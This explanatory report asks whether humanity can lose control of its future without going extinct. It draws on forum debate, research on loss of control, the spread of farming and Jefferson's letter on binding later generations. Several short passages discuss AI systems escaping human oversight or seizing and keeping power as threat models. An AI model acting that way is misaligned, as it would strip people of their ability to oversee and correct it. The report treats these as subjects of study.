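# Can humanity lose control of the future without going extinct?

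## What "losing control of the future" can mean

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have long discussed whether it could kill everyone. Many of them now also say that humanity could "lose control of its future" while people go on living. Academics, AI companies and governments all write about loss of control, but the phrase has no settled meaning. Whether humanity can lose control without going extinct depends on which meaning a speaker intends.

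Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out the ambiguity in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who work on AI risk publish (he writes there as bgarfinkel). The word that troubled him was "losing". If no generation has ever really chosen the long-run future, as he thinks, then it is unclear what an AI disaster would take away. He proposed three narrower concerns, each a description of what might follow if humanity handles AI badly:

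- Even the most powerful people have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- People in the future are unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in, because an unusually large part of what they want goes unmet.
- Humanity has a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating closely and then fixing some things in place, and it misses that opportunity.

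Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a population could be content without having any influence, or miserable despite having it. The missed opportunity need not make anyone's life worse than it is today, since people could carry on as their ancestors did. Garfinkel adds in a footnote that missing the opportunity is bad only if the generation in question would have chosen something better than what happens by default.

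None of these three outcomes requires AI systems to disobey anyone. An AI system is aligned if it does what its developers or users intend, and Garfinkel thought all three outcomes conceivable even if AI systems are roughly aligned in this sense. His example of a missed opportunity was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear weapons under international control, which failed far more because of politics than because of how engineers had designed the bomb. People could also lose personal influence while AI systems remain obedient. If every firm and army ran AI systems that followed orders perfectly, but any leader who overruled their advice fell behind a rival who did not, leaders would have very little room to do anything except what the systems recommended. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, similarly argued in an August 2025 interview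 with Robert Wiblin that even if researchers solve alignment, economic and political forces could still lead humans to lose control over the future.

Garfinkel told a commenter that someone who had assumed solving alignment would be nearly enough to keep humanity in control should expect somewhat less from technical alignment research and relatively more from research on coordination. He made the point mainly to correct how people picture the problem, and much less to cast doubt on alignment work.

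The word "humanity" is also ambiguous, as emerged in the replies to his post. One commenter felt that humanity was losing control because AI opens up futures that people today would endorse much less than whatever future humans would otherwise have chosen. Garfinkel answered that whether the outcome will be worse is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. The commenter then realised that they had been thinking only about outcomes because they had taken "humanity" to mean the people alive now, when it could also mean the people alive at any given time. People alive today will be dead in the year 3000, so their control over that year can only be a matter of whether it turns out as they would have wished. If "humanity" means whoever is alive at the time, one can also ask how much say the people of the year 3000 have over the year 4000.

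A later commenter credits a user named Pablo with another suggestion, that AI might cause humanity to lose the potential to control its future. This version avoids the objection that nobody has ever been in control, because humanity can lose a potential it has never used. The commenter went further and argued that AI will take control one way or another, so shaping the transition is humanity's first and last opportunity to take control. The commenter conceded that this is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several, but thought it so much more important that people working on AI risk might reasonably act as if it were true.

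### Control of AI systems, of one's own life and of the long-run future

Part of the confusion is that people might have control over different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the literature is about control of AI systems themselves, which is lost when an AI escapes human oversight and nobody can constrain what it does. The paper focuses more on control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Writers often imply that losing control of AI means losing control of these things too, and the paper criticizes them for not always making clear how this would happen.

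People can lose control of something they care about without any AI gaining control of anything. In one of the paper's examples, a court system receives so much fake evidence made with AI that judges can no longer do their job. People can also lose control of an AI without lasting harm. For example, a company might fail for a week to shut down a misbehaving program.

Control over one's own life is also different from control over the long-run future. Garfinkel uses the example of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans inside a simulated world. He suggests that these people may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, because hunter-gatherers had so little. But they have far less control over their own lives. A band of hunter-gatherers could decide where to camp and whom to live with, and still have no say in what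 its descendants' world would be like.

The long-run future is the hardest of the three to control, partly because no one lives long enough to see the results. It also matters most to this report's question, since a person can lose control of an AI system or of their own life while humanity keeps control of its future.

### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues think that most writers on loss of control never define control. By their own definition, someone is in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve those goals. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires.

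Each of these qualifications rules out some cases. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does. A lottery winner gets what they wanted but was never in control, because luck is not reliable. Travelling faster than light is not a plausible goal, because physics forbids it. What counts as plausible changes with circumstances. Landing on the moon was a hopeless goal for most of history but a reasonable one by the 1960s. Chin and colleagues leave both "plausible" and "reliable" to be judged case by case.

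One way to analyze control is to distinguish the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to achieve them. In an office with a thermostat, the person who picks the temperature is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. The two can overlap. When the United States decided to put a man on the moon, the government set the goal and was also part of the system for reaching it, along with a workforce of up to 400,000.

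The first of four requirements for control is that the entity must be able to set goals and revise them when things change. A rejected job applicant, for example, can apply elsewhere or retire early. Someone who cannot give up a goal that has become unattainable has lost part of their control, however capable they are otherwise.

Second, the system needs a working control loop. It senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses what the action changed. Any of these steps can fail. Good decisions also depend on a good model of the surroundings, including the later effects of the system's actions.

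The third requirement is requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It means that the system must have enough capacity to handle whatever happens in its surroundings. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it. A powerful heater also lacks it if its thermostat reads the temperature only once a year. So does a powerful heater that is set never to run at full power, because only capacity that the system would use counts.

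Fourth, where a system has parts with goals of their own, those goals must fit well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but it doesn't need them to share its other views. This requirement is broader than AI alignment because it also covers drivers, departments and citizens. It conflicts with the requirement of variety. Giving drivers more discretion lets the company cope with more kinds of trouble, but it also gives them more ways to pursue things the company does not want.

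No one meets all four requirements perfectly, so control on this account is always a matter of degree. It also depends on whose control we mean and at what level. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without controlling each sheep. Someone can also be in control of one goal but not another, even when the second is part of the first. Losing control is also ordinary. People miss trains, governments lose elections, and societies suffer epidemics.

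If Chin and colleagues are right, humanity loses some control all the time without going extinct. They emphasize whether a loss is recoverable. Some failures die down because the people affected can regroup and choose new goals, while others spread until nobody is left who can do so.

### Humanity has no single decision-maker

This account is harder to apply to humanity than to a company. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade, imitate and persuade one another. Chin and colleagues therefore describe control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

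Their best example of success is the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that certain industrial chemicals (CFCs) were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, and the bans took effect. The layer then gradually began to recover. This process had all three steps of the control loop, although no single person or body ran it.

They then describe how AI could interfere with each requirement. Some people already argue that AI ought to succeed humanity, and if that view spread, humanity might give up setting goals. On the control loop, Chin and colleagues look at war. They know of no evidence that AI has pushed humanity towards conflict, but armies have reportedly used autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine. On variety, they fear that a few similar AI models will replace many human decision-makers whose mistakes were unrelated, so that everyone makes the same mistake at once. By one estimate they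 cite, three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to large language models by late 2025.

Chin and colleagues' evidence for the last requirement, the fit between people's goals and humanity's, concerns recommendation algorithms. In a 2023 field experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the platform X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative. The effect lasted after people went back to a chronological feed. This is good evidence that an algorithm can shift opinions without anyone having asked for the shift. But that shift is far smaller than a change in the goals of the whole species, which Chin and colleagues suggest small biases could add up to over months or years.

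Chin and colleagues also say that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout its history, which is close to the opposite of what Garfinkel says. Some of this disagreement may be about how to tell what humanity's goals are. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer goals from behaviour. For instance, mathematics as a field has the goal of finding mathematical truths, although nobody set that goal. Applying the same method to humanity would make control too easy to have, because whatever people ended up doing would look like their goal, and it would be hard to find a case in which humanity failed to get what it wanted. Chin and colleagues use a more demanding test in their discussion of algorithms, where they warn that humanity's goals could drift away from the ideals that people on aggregate would choose.

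A test of that kind is central to Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which examines whether competition will determine the future instead. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The test compares that future with the one the most powerful actors would have brought about if they had been able to choose deliberately beforehand. A compromise that leaves everyone a little unsatisfied still counts as a choice if those actors might have bargained their way to it. Choosing also requires extensive knowledge of long-run consequences, and Assadi considers it very much open to doubt that people could know enough.

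Assadi sets a low bar, however, for how many people have to take part. If some group of humans once decided what goals to give very capable AI systems, and those systems then preserved the goals, he would count this as humanity choosing its future. Many readers would object that the group might be a handful of executives or one dictator, and that nearly all of humanity would then lose control when the decision was made.

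### Three readings

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that humanity could lose control of its future has at least three readings.

On the outcome-based reading, humanity loses control if the future goes much worse, by the values of people alive now, than it otherwise would have. The commenter on the forum first understood the phrase this way. Of the three readings, it is the furthest from the everyday meaning of control, because something can go much worse for people who never had control over it, as when a hailstorm destroys a farmer's crop. This reading also requires specifying which alternative future is the standard of comparison.

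On the generation-relative reading, humanity loses control if the people living at some time have less power to choose what comes next than earlier people had. This definition doesn't depend on whether the future is good. If a generation's grandchildren have less of this power than it had, that is a loss of control, whether that generation used its power well or badly. Anyone using this reading has to specify how far back the comparison goes.

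On the potential-based reading, which Pablo suggested, humanity loses control if it loses the chance ever to steer its future, whether or not it has steered before. People who believe that humanity has always drifted can therefore accept this reading. The loss must be permanent, so a century in which nobody can steer does not count if people in the following century can.

Garfinkel's three concerns match these readings only loosely. The missed opportunity is a potential-based concern, at least if the opportunity never returns. His concern about personal influence is nearest to the generation-relative reading, but it is also about people's power over their own lives, the loss of which is better called disempowerment. The concern about dissatisfied people fits none of the three readings, because it depends on the preferences of the people who will live in the future, and they might judge their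 world very differently from how people alive today would.

### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The term "existential catastrophe" only partly settles which reading is the important one, because philosophers define it in several ways. In a version that Assadi quotes, Nick Bostrom describes an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord had earlier proposed, in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), defining it as an event that causes the loss of most expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, added up over all futures.

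Bostrom's definition and Ord's are closest to the potential-based reading, because both are about what remains possible and neither depends on whether humanity was steering before. But Bostrom and Ord mean the potential for a good future, while the potential-based reading is about the chance to steer. These differ if someone or something else could settle an excellent future for humanity, which would then lose the chance to steer while fulfilling its potential for a good future. One could reply that no future is really good unless people choose it themselves, but a person can accept either definition without accepting that claim about value.

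Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is closest to the outcome-based reading, since it adds up value regardless of who did the choosing. Unlike that reading, it does not tie value to what people alive now happen to care about. It also lets an event count as a catastrophe even if every future remains possible. Suppose a war cuts the chance of a wonderful future from 50% to 1%, and all other futures are worth almost nothing. Humanity has kept its potential in a strict sense, because the wonderful future is still possible, but it has lost about 98% of the expected value.

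None of the definitions matches the generation-relative reading. Later people having less power than earlier people had is an existential catastrophe only if it leads to something else, such as a much worse future. The same is true of futures that nobody chose. Assadi calls the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential through competition "value erosion", and thinks it plausible that this is an existential risk. He thinks that whether an evolutionary future would amount to value erosion depends on how good or bad that future would be, and he leaves the question open.

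### An invented example with four worlds

A small example, invented for this report, shows how much the three readings differ. Its numbers are not estimates.

This example has two generations, one after the other. Generation 1 rates possible futures from 0 (terrible) to 100 (as good as it can imagine). Each generation makes a choice that may affect what comes after it. A generation's span is the gap, on its own ratings, between the results of its best and worst choices. A large span means the generation's choice matters a lot, and a span of zero means it doesn't matter at all.

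We can compare four hypothetical worlds, each with two successive generations, generation 1 and generation 2. The first world is like today's, in which each generation can influence the future slightly. In the second, competition among AI systems moves the future in a direction generation 1 dislikes, but people can still influence it as much as before. In the third, a benevolent AI arrives whatever generation 1 does, and runs things well from then on. In the fourth, generation 1 uses AI to lock in its own values, so generation 2 can't change anything.

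| World | Generation 1's rating if it chooses best | Generation 1's span | Generation 2's span | Outcome-based loss? | Generation-relative loss? | Potential-based loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 58 | 6 | 6 | No (the standard of comparison) | No | No |
| Competing AIs | 35 | 6 | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Benevolent AI | 90 | 0 | 0 | No | No, between these two generations | Yes |
| Lock-in | 95 | 80 | 0 | No | Yes | No |

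On the outcome-based reading, we compare each world's rating with today's 58. Only the world of competing AIs rates lower, by 23 points. People in it have exactly as much power to choose as people have today, but their options are worse.

The generation-relative reading depends on how the span changes from one generation to the next. In the lock-in world it falls from 80 to 0, so generation 2 has lost all the power that generation 1 had, even though generation 1 is about as happy with the result as it could be. The span does not change in today's world or in the world of competing AIs. In the benevolent AI's world neither generation has any power, so generation 2 has lost none. If an earlier generation in that world had a span of 6, generation 1 would be the one that lost control.

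For the potential-based reading, suppose the chance to steer is gone when no generation, present or future, has a span above zero. Only the benevolent AI's world fits that description. In the lock-in world, humanity had a chance to steer and used it. Generation 1 would rate the benevolent AI's world at 90, far above anything it could have secured for itself in today's world, but that future is a foregone conclusion in Chin and colleagues' sense, like the sunrise.

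So humanity loses control in a different world under each reading. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree, for every world except today's, about whether humanity has lost control.

Some of these verdicts are fragile. The rating of 95 in the lock-in world assumes that generation 1 makes its best choice. With a span of 80, its worst choice leads to a future that it would rate at 15. If those were the only two possible results, generation 1 would need about a 54% chance of choosing well for the gamble to match today's 58. This illustrates the point in Garfinkel's footnote that an opportunity to take control is worth having only if the people who take it choose well enough.

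Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends just as much on what it is compared with. Competing AIs leave generation 1 with 35 points, about 40% below the baseline of 58. If the ratings are treated as a measure of value, this is not an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which requires the loss of "most" of the value. But if generation 1 would otherwise have locked in its values successfully and reached 95, the loss is about 63%, and the same outcome qualifies.

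The potential-based verdicts rest on a very low threshold. A span of 6 out of 100 is not much steering, and someone might say that humanity has a real chance to steer only if some generation gets a span of, for example, 50. Neither generation in today's world has that, but a later one might. In the world of competing AIs, no generation would ever get it if the competition never ended, so that world would count as a potential-based loss as well as an outcome-based one.

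The spans also involve two simplifications. Each generation uses its own ratings, so 6 points may not mean the same to generation 2 as to generation 1, particularly if the two care about different things. The example also treats a generation as a single chooser, which no real generation is. In today's world, the small span is most naturally understood to include only what people could agree on and carry out together.

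People disagree about whether 6 is the right sort of number for today, and some would put it lower. The essay *Are We Losing Control?* describes technology as the product of a Darwinian process in which humans supply the mutations, and concludes that people have much less control over the results than they think. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano is more hopeful about the present. He writes that people who think and talk about the future they want are, for now, a powerful force that can steer humanity's course, though he expects human reasoning to weaken compared with new forms of reasoning. A reader who agrees with him might give generation 1 a span of 40, and expect the span to fall to 6 for generation 2 once AI systems compete. The world of competing AIs would then be a loss on the generation-relative reading too.

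## The spread of farming, which nobody chose

How much control humanity could lose depends partly on how much it has ever had. The standard historical test case is the shift from hunting and gathering to farming, which began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East. Garfinkel lists some of what followed: states grew more complex, slavery became common, disease spread, and social hierarchies and divisions between men and women became stricter. He points out that no one decided any of this should happen.

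Nobody decided that farming should replace foraging across most of the world. People made smaller decisions, such as whether to plant more one year or stay in one place over the winter.

### How farming spread

Assadi attributes the spread of farming to competition over land. Farming gets more food from a given area than foraging does, so farming communities grew larger than their foraging neighbours. As they grew, they came into conflict with foragers over land, and the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. The foragers then had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone lived by farming.

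A band that preferred foraging could keep foraging only as long as no farmers wanted its land. Some of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean still live much as their ancestors did, and Assadi suggests that the sea protected them until ships could reach the islands. Most bands had no such protection, and they had no way to agree with every other band on Earth to refuse farming. Farming was also hard to undo, because once a valley had filled with people who lived on crops, there would not have been enough wild food for all of them.

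Evidence from Europe supports the claim about numbers. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) compares simulations of the farmers' migration with DNA from 67 prehistoric people. It estimates that the farmers' effective population was about five times that of the foragers, with a likely range of three to seven. Effective population is a genetic measure, so it is only a rough guide to how many people there were. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites as a proxy for population in the central Mediterranean. Population there started to grow about 8,100 years ago, when farming arrived, and peaked some 600 years later, but then declined for about a thousand years.

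### Whether farmers replaced foragers or converted them

Archaeologists have long debated whether farming spread through Europe because farmers moved in or because the foragers already there learned it from their neighbours. Ancient DNA suggests that it was mostly because farmers moved in. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated farmers and foragers who move, have children, compete for food and sometimes learn from one another. They looked for settings that reproduced both the ancestry of 618 early European farmers and the speed at which farming crossed the continent, about one kilometre a year. In the settings that fit, fewer than 0.1% of farmers converted a forager each year, and almost everyone had children within their own group. They needed the ancestry data because realistic rates of conversion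 hardly change the speed.

Some foragers did take up farming. Local foragers in Anatolia, now part of Turkey, did so before farming spread to Europe. *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking* notes that early farmers in central Europe usually gave people of very recent forager ancestry a farmer's burial, with farmers' belongings.

The evidence fits less well with the idea that farmers took the land by force. Tsoupas and colleagues compared six versions of the migration, and in the best match, with a probability of 0.77, farmers and foragers mixed more over time in each place. The two groups lived alongside each other for many generations, and in some areas for thousands of years. Tsoupas and colleagues infer that competition was limited, but they estimated its strength only for the northern part of the route and assumed full competition further south.

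Foraging could have disappeared even without much fighting, because a group that grows faster eventually makes up most of the population. Suppose, for illustration, that farmers and foragers start out equal in number and the farmers outgrow the foragers by 0.2% a year. After a thousand years there would be about seven farmers for every forager. So Assadi's explanation holds up reasonably well if "competition" includes outnumbering people as well as defeating them.

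### What farming cost the first farmers

Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen farming if they had been given a choice, because early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives three possible reasons for this. Early farmers faced a greater risk of famine, ate a narrower range of nutrients, and were exposed to more infections because they lived in settled villages.

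Much of the evidence comes from height, because hunger and illness in childhood can stunt growth. But height also depends on genes, and Europe's farmers and foragers had mostly different ancestors. For each of 167 prehistoric Europeans, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares height estimated from the long bones with a genetic score that adds up the effects of gene variants linked to height in modern Europeans.

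Relative to the heights predicted from their genes, people of the Neolithic (the early farming period) were on average 3.82 cm shorter than people who lived before farming. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for general ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 cm and that probability rose to 12%, above the usual 5% cutoff for ruling out chance. They think the second adjustment overcorrects, because it partly counts the same genes twice, but they still recommend caution. Only 23 of the skeletons were from before farming, and the genetic predictions explained only about 8% of the variation in height.

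Genes may explain more of the difference. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that European foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply with the transition to agriculture. If so, farmers would have been shorter even with plenty to eat. But Cox, Nicklisch and colleagues found in *Socio-cultural practices may have affected sex differences in stature* that foragers come out genetically shorter or taller than early farmers depending on how one calculates the genetic scores for height.

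Cox and colleagues also found that farming harmed some groups more than others. Among early farmers in north-central Europe, women's thigh bones were about 2 cm shorter than those of women further south, while men's were about the same length in both places. The researchers found no difference in genetic scores that would explain this. More than half of the northerners had tooth enamel defects that indicate childhood stress, compared with about 20% of the southerners, and the defects were about equally common in both sexes. Cox and colleagues suggest that northern communities favoured boys in ways that helped them recover.

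The timing also suggests that farming did not cause the whole decline in height. Parkinson and colleagues found that people in the central Mediterranean had been getting shorter for thousands of years before farming. The decline became steeper about 9,000 years ago, roughly 900 years before farming arrived, and average height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. Farming may have made the decline worse.

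The damage was also temporary. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and describe stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Milk may have helped in some regions. Western University's *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023) describes a comparison of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites. Between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago, people became bigger in regions where they evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, contrary to the trend elsewhere.

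Farming probably harmed the health of many early European farmers, but how much is uncertain. We also can't infer from people's height what they preferred. Farming communities had more surviving children, and some foragers might have accepted being a few centimetres shorter in exchange for that. Having more surviving children also explains how farming could spread even if it made people less healthy, because competition favoured communities with more descendants, whether or not those descendants were well fed. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it.

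### Why no generation may have chosen the future

Garfinkel concludes from cases like this that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift. Under strong competition, a generation can adopt any way of life it likes, but one that puts it at a disadvantage will not last. Even without competition, customs can drift. If each generation passes on slightly different customs from the ones it learned, the changes can add up to something that nobody at the start intended. He also thinks nobody meaningfully chose, or even really understood, the transition to the modern world.

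He gives more weight to technology and economic competition than to drifting values. He thinks that changes in technology and the economy, to a significant degree, made people less egalitarian and more in favour of slavery. Those changes in attitude were not why people took up farming. One commenter agreed with him about the past but expected values to matter more from now on, as people gain more power to shape their surroundings.

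There are good counterexamples, at least over centuries. Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years, and Garfinkel himself mentions early Christians as a group with a lasting influence. Another commenter pointed to vegetarianism, which has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. The comparison is strongest for southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. The commenter argued that this difference matters a great deal because factory farming is plausibly among the larger sources of human-caused suffering.

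Garfinkel called this a good example and agreed that cultural differences can be important and persistent. But he thinks technology explains more over long enough periods, because it affects which kinds of society arise and survive. He guessed that the average societies of 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much without technological and economic change.

This is an intuition, as he says, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it. It also leaves a lot of room for culture, since two villages that both grew wheat could treat their daughters very differently. Cox and colleagues compared farming populations with broadly similar technology and concluded that culture did more than environment or genes to produce their differences in height.

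However, a custom can last without anyone having controlled the future. Early Christians wanted their faith to spread, and it did, but they did not choose what medieval Europe would be like. Chin and colleagues' definition of control also requires that people can rely on succeeding, and early Christians could not, since most new religious movements never grow nearly as large. Religions are therefore better evidence that some groups have had lasting influence than that any generation has been in control.

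Assadi adds that the modern world may give people too much confidence in their ability to choose. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and he thinks this probably makes their economies less competitive. They can do this partly because people today live far above subsistence. Technology also changes so quickly that competition has little time to eliminate a disadvantageous practice before conditions change. If growth and technological change eventually stop, competition will have time to eliminate such practices. This is a reason not to assume that the pattern of the last few centuries will continue indefinitely, but it does not show that growth will stop soon.

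### Assadi's three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi fears that competition, rather than choice, could again set humanity's direction, and his main historical example is farming. Such an "evolutionary future" would not necessarily be bad. The term excludes competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as a country's elections.

Such a future could come about in two ways. If technology stops advancing, whichever practices are most competitive at that point could stay dominant forever. Competition could also change what people or their successors want, so that even if they later got a chance to stop competing, they would choose according to the new values. For example, settlers spreading through space might lose out if they used resources for anything except making more settlers, until hardly anyone was left who wanted anything else.

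Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent this. One is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give an advantage but have bad long-run effects. States might form one voluntarily, but today's international bodies are far from being one, since they can withhold aid or market access but cannot compel a state that defies them. One country might also conquer the rest after pulling far ahead. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and a similar jump from 15% might leave a country with nearly all of it. No government has ever ruled the whole world, though, and one that did would have to last a very long time, since even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

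The second condition is strong multilateral coordination, in which many independent actors agree to hold back and keep to the agreement. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved over by one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder, because they hide information from one another and cannot easily commit themselves to keeping an agreement. For example, if two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war and divide the disputed land accordingly, the stronger country can then use its extra land to demand more.

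Technology might help, for example through reliable lie detectors or machines that two rivals build together to enforce a treaty. But it might also help cheats. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate but accepted fake warheads as real. He also doubts the popular idea that advanced AI systems will coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code, because their own workings may be about as hard for them to read as our brains are for us.

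The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, makes coordination unnecessary. If defence is much easier than attack, a community can live as it likes without losing its territory to more competitive neighbours, as the Andaman Islanders did, protected by the sea. Distances in space might one day offer similar protection. But a group that hoped for this protection might first have to compete hard for a very long time and put off the life it wanted.

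### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi doesn't estimate how likely an evolutionary future is. Instead he gives a formula that readers can use with their own probabilities. It assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the other two)

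For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance of no world government. If there is none, they see a 60% chance that strong coordination also fails. If both fail, they see a 50% chance that there is no strong defensive advantage. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so this person should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. If they also think there is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct or uncontrolled AI systems seize power first, Assadi's adjustment reduces this to 0.21 × 0.9, or about 19%.

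The result is a lower bound because meeting a condition does not guarantee success. A world government might collapse after a few centuries, or never try to restrain competition. But the bound is too high if competition could fade for a reason other than the three.

The second and third chances of failure apply only to worlds where the earlier conditions have already failed. A world whose states could not form a government is probably one whose states are bad at cooperating, so the later conditions are more likely to fail too. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met regardless of the others, the bound is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If we raise the second and third chances of failure to 60% to account for the connection, the bound becomes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2%. This supports Assadi's view that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence that at least one condition will hold.

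The formula can also show how much an intervention might help. If better treaties lowered the chance that coordination fails from 60% to 50% in the first example, the bound would fall from 21% to 17.5%. Assadi warns that the real effect may be small, because the more history depends on competition, the less deliberate efforts are likely to change it. Promoting a world government could also be dangerous, because that government might become a tyranny with no rivals left to outperform it.

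The formula leaves out drift, which Garfinkel gives as a second reason why generations do not choose the future. None of Assadi's conditions would necessarily stop it. Even if a world government ended competition completely, its leaders could still be replaced, a few at a time, by people with very different values.

### Whether people can lose control they never had

One could argue from this that humanity cannot lose control of its future, because no generation has ever had control of the long-run future to lose. Garfinkel does not go this far, and he thinks AI could still lead to a very bad future.

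The first premise is too strong if we take it literally. Control comes in degrees, and people have had some, as the recovery of the ozone layer shows. If AI took away that limited control, later generations would have less than people have now.

The second premise overlooks the potential-based reading. A seventeen-year-old has never voted, but if her government abolishes elections, she loses the chance to vote. Humanity's past failures are only limited evidence about whether it has a comparable chance to lose because, as Assadi points out, the technology for solving global coordination problems did not exist for most of history. Stone Age bands could not have formed a world government even if they had wanted one.

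This reply works only if the chance is real. At least one of Assadi's conditions must be achievable, and people must be able to learn enough about the long-run effects of their actions to make use of it. An AI disaster must also remove the chance permanently. AI systems that seized power and kept it would do that, but a failed treaty might not if countries could try again fifty years later.

The spread of farming did not remove humanity's chance to gain control of the future. Foragers might well have disliked the world that came after them, which would make farming a loss on the outcome-based reading. But they already had very little power over the long run, and their descendants could still gain more. Writing, large states and modern science all came after farming, and it is hard to imagine global coordination without them.

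The stronger claim from the forum, that AI is humanity's first and last opportunity to take control, requires more assumptions, including that AI will take control whatever people do. That is not obvious, because Garfinkel's argument applies to AI systems too. If many of them compete, they might run everything and still have no more say over the long-run future than early farmers had. To control that future, they would have to escape competition, which by Assadi's account means meeting one of his three conditions.

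The stronger claim also requires that no other comparable opportunity will ever arise, or that AI will settle matters before one does. Assadi mentions some candidates. If people stopped dying of old age, for example, leaders could stay in office indefinitely, and values would no longer change just because one generation replaced another.

The commenter's case for acting on the stronger claim anyway depends on how much more is at stake if it is true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is the only opportunity and a 40% chance that it is one of several. The first possibility should then count for more in their decisions only if shaping AI well matters more than four times as much when it is the only opportunity.

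## Constitutions that bind later generations

People who write constitutions usually want to settle some things for people not yet born, whereas nobody planned for later generations to live by farming. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written from Paris on 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation may not bind the next. The US Constitution had then been in force for six months, and the French were drafting one of their own.

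### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a thing and enjoy what it produces without owning it. If a landowner could leave his debts attached to his land, he could spend several generations' income from it in his lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same must be true of a whole society, since its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

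To work out how long a society may bind itself, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for up to 34 years, at 22 for up to 33, and at 54 for only one. Real populations gain and lose members every day, so one generation never replaces another all at once. He therefore let a commitment last until most of the adults alive when it was made have died.

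Jefferson calculated this period from the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died. If that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table, the population would stay at 617,703, including 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded up to 19 years. He allowed for corrections, such as a longer period in a country where adults live longer.

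Jefferson's main concern was public debt. He imagined that Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoa, at no interest for 19 years and 12⅝% a year forever afterwards, and had spent it on food and drink. (The later rate is roughly 5% interest on a loan that has compounded at 5% for 19 years.) He thought the next generation would owe the Genoese nothing. He also thought that every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

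Jefferson argued that the power to repeal laws is not enough to keep the living free. It would be enough only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which he said was true of no government, because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. Under the rule he proposed, a bad law would lapse unless someone managed to renew it.

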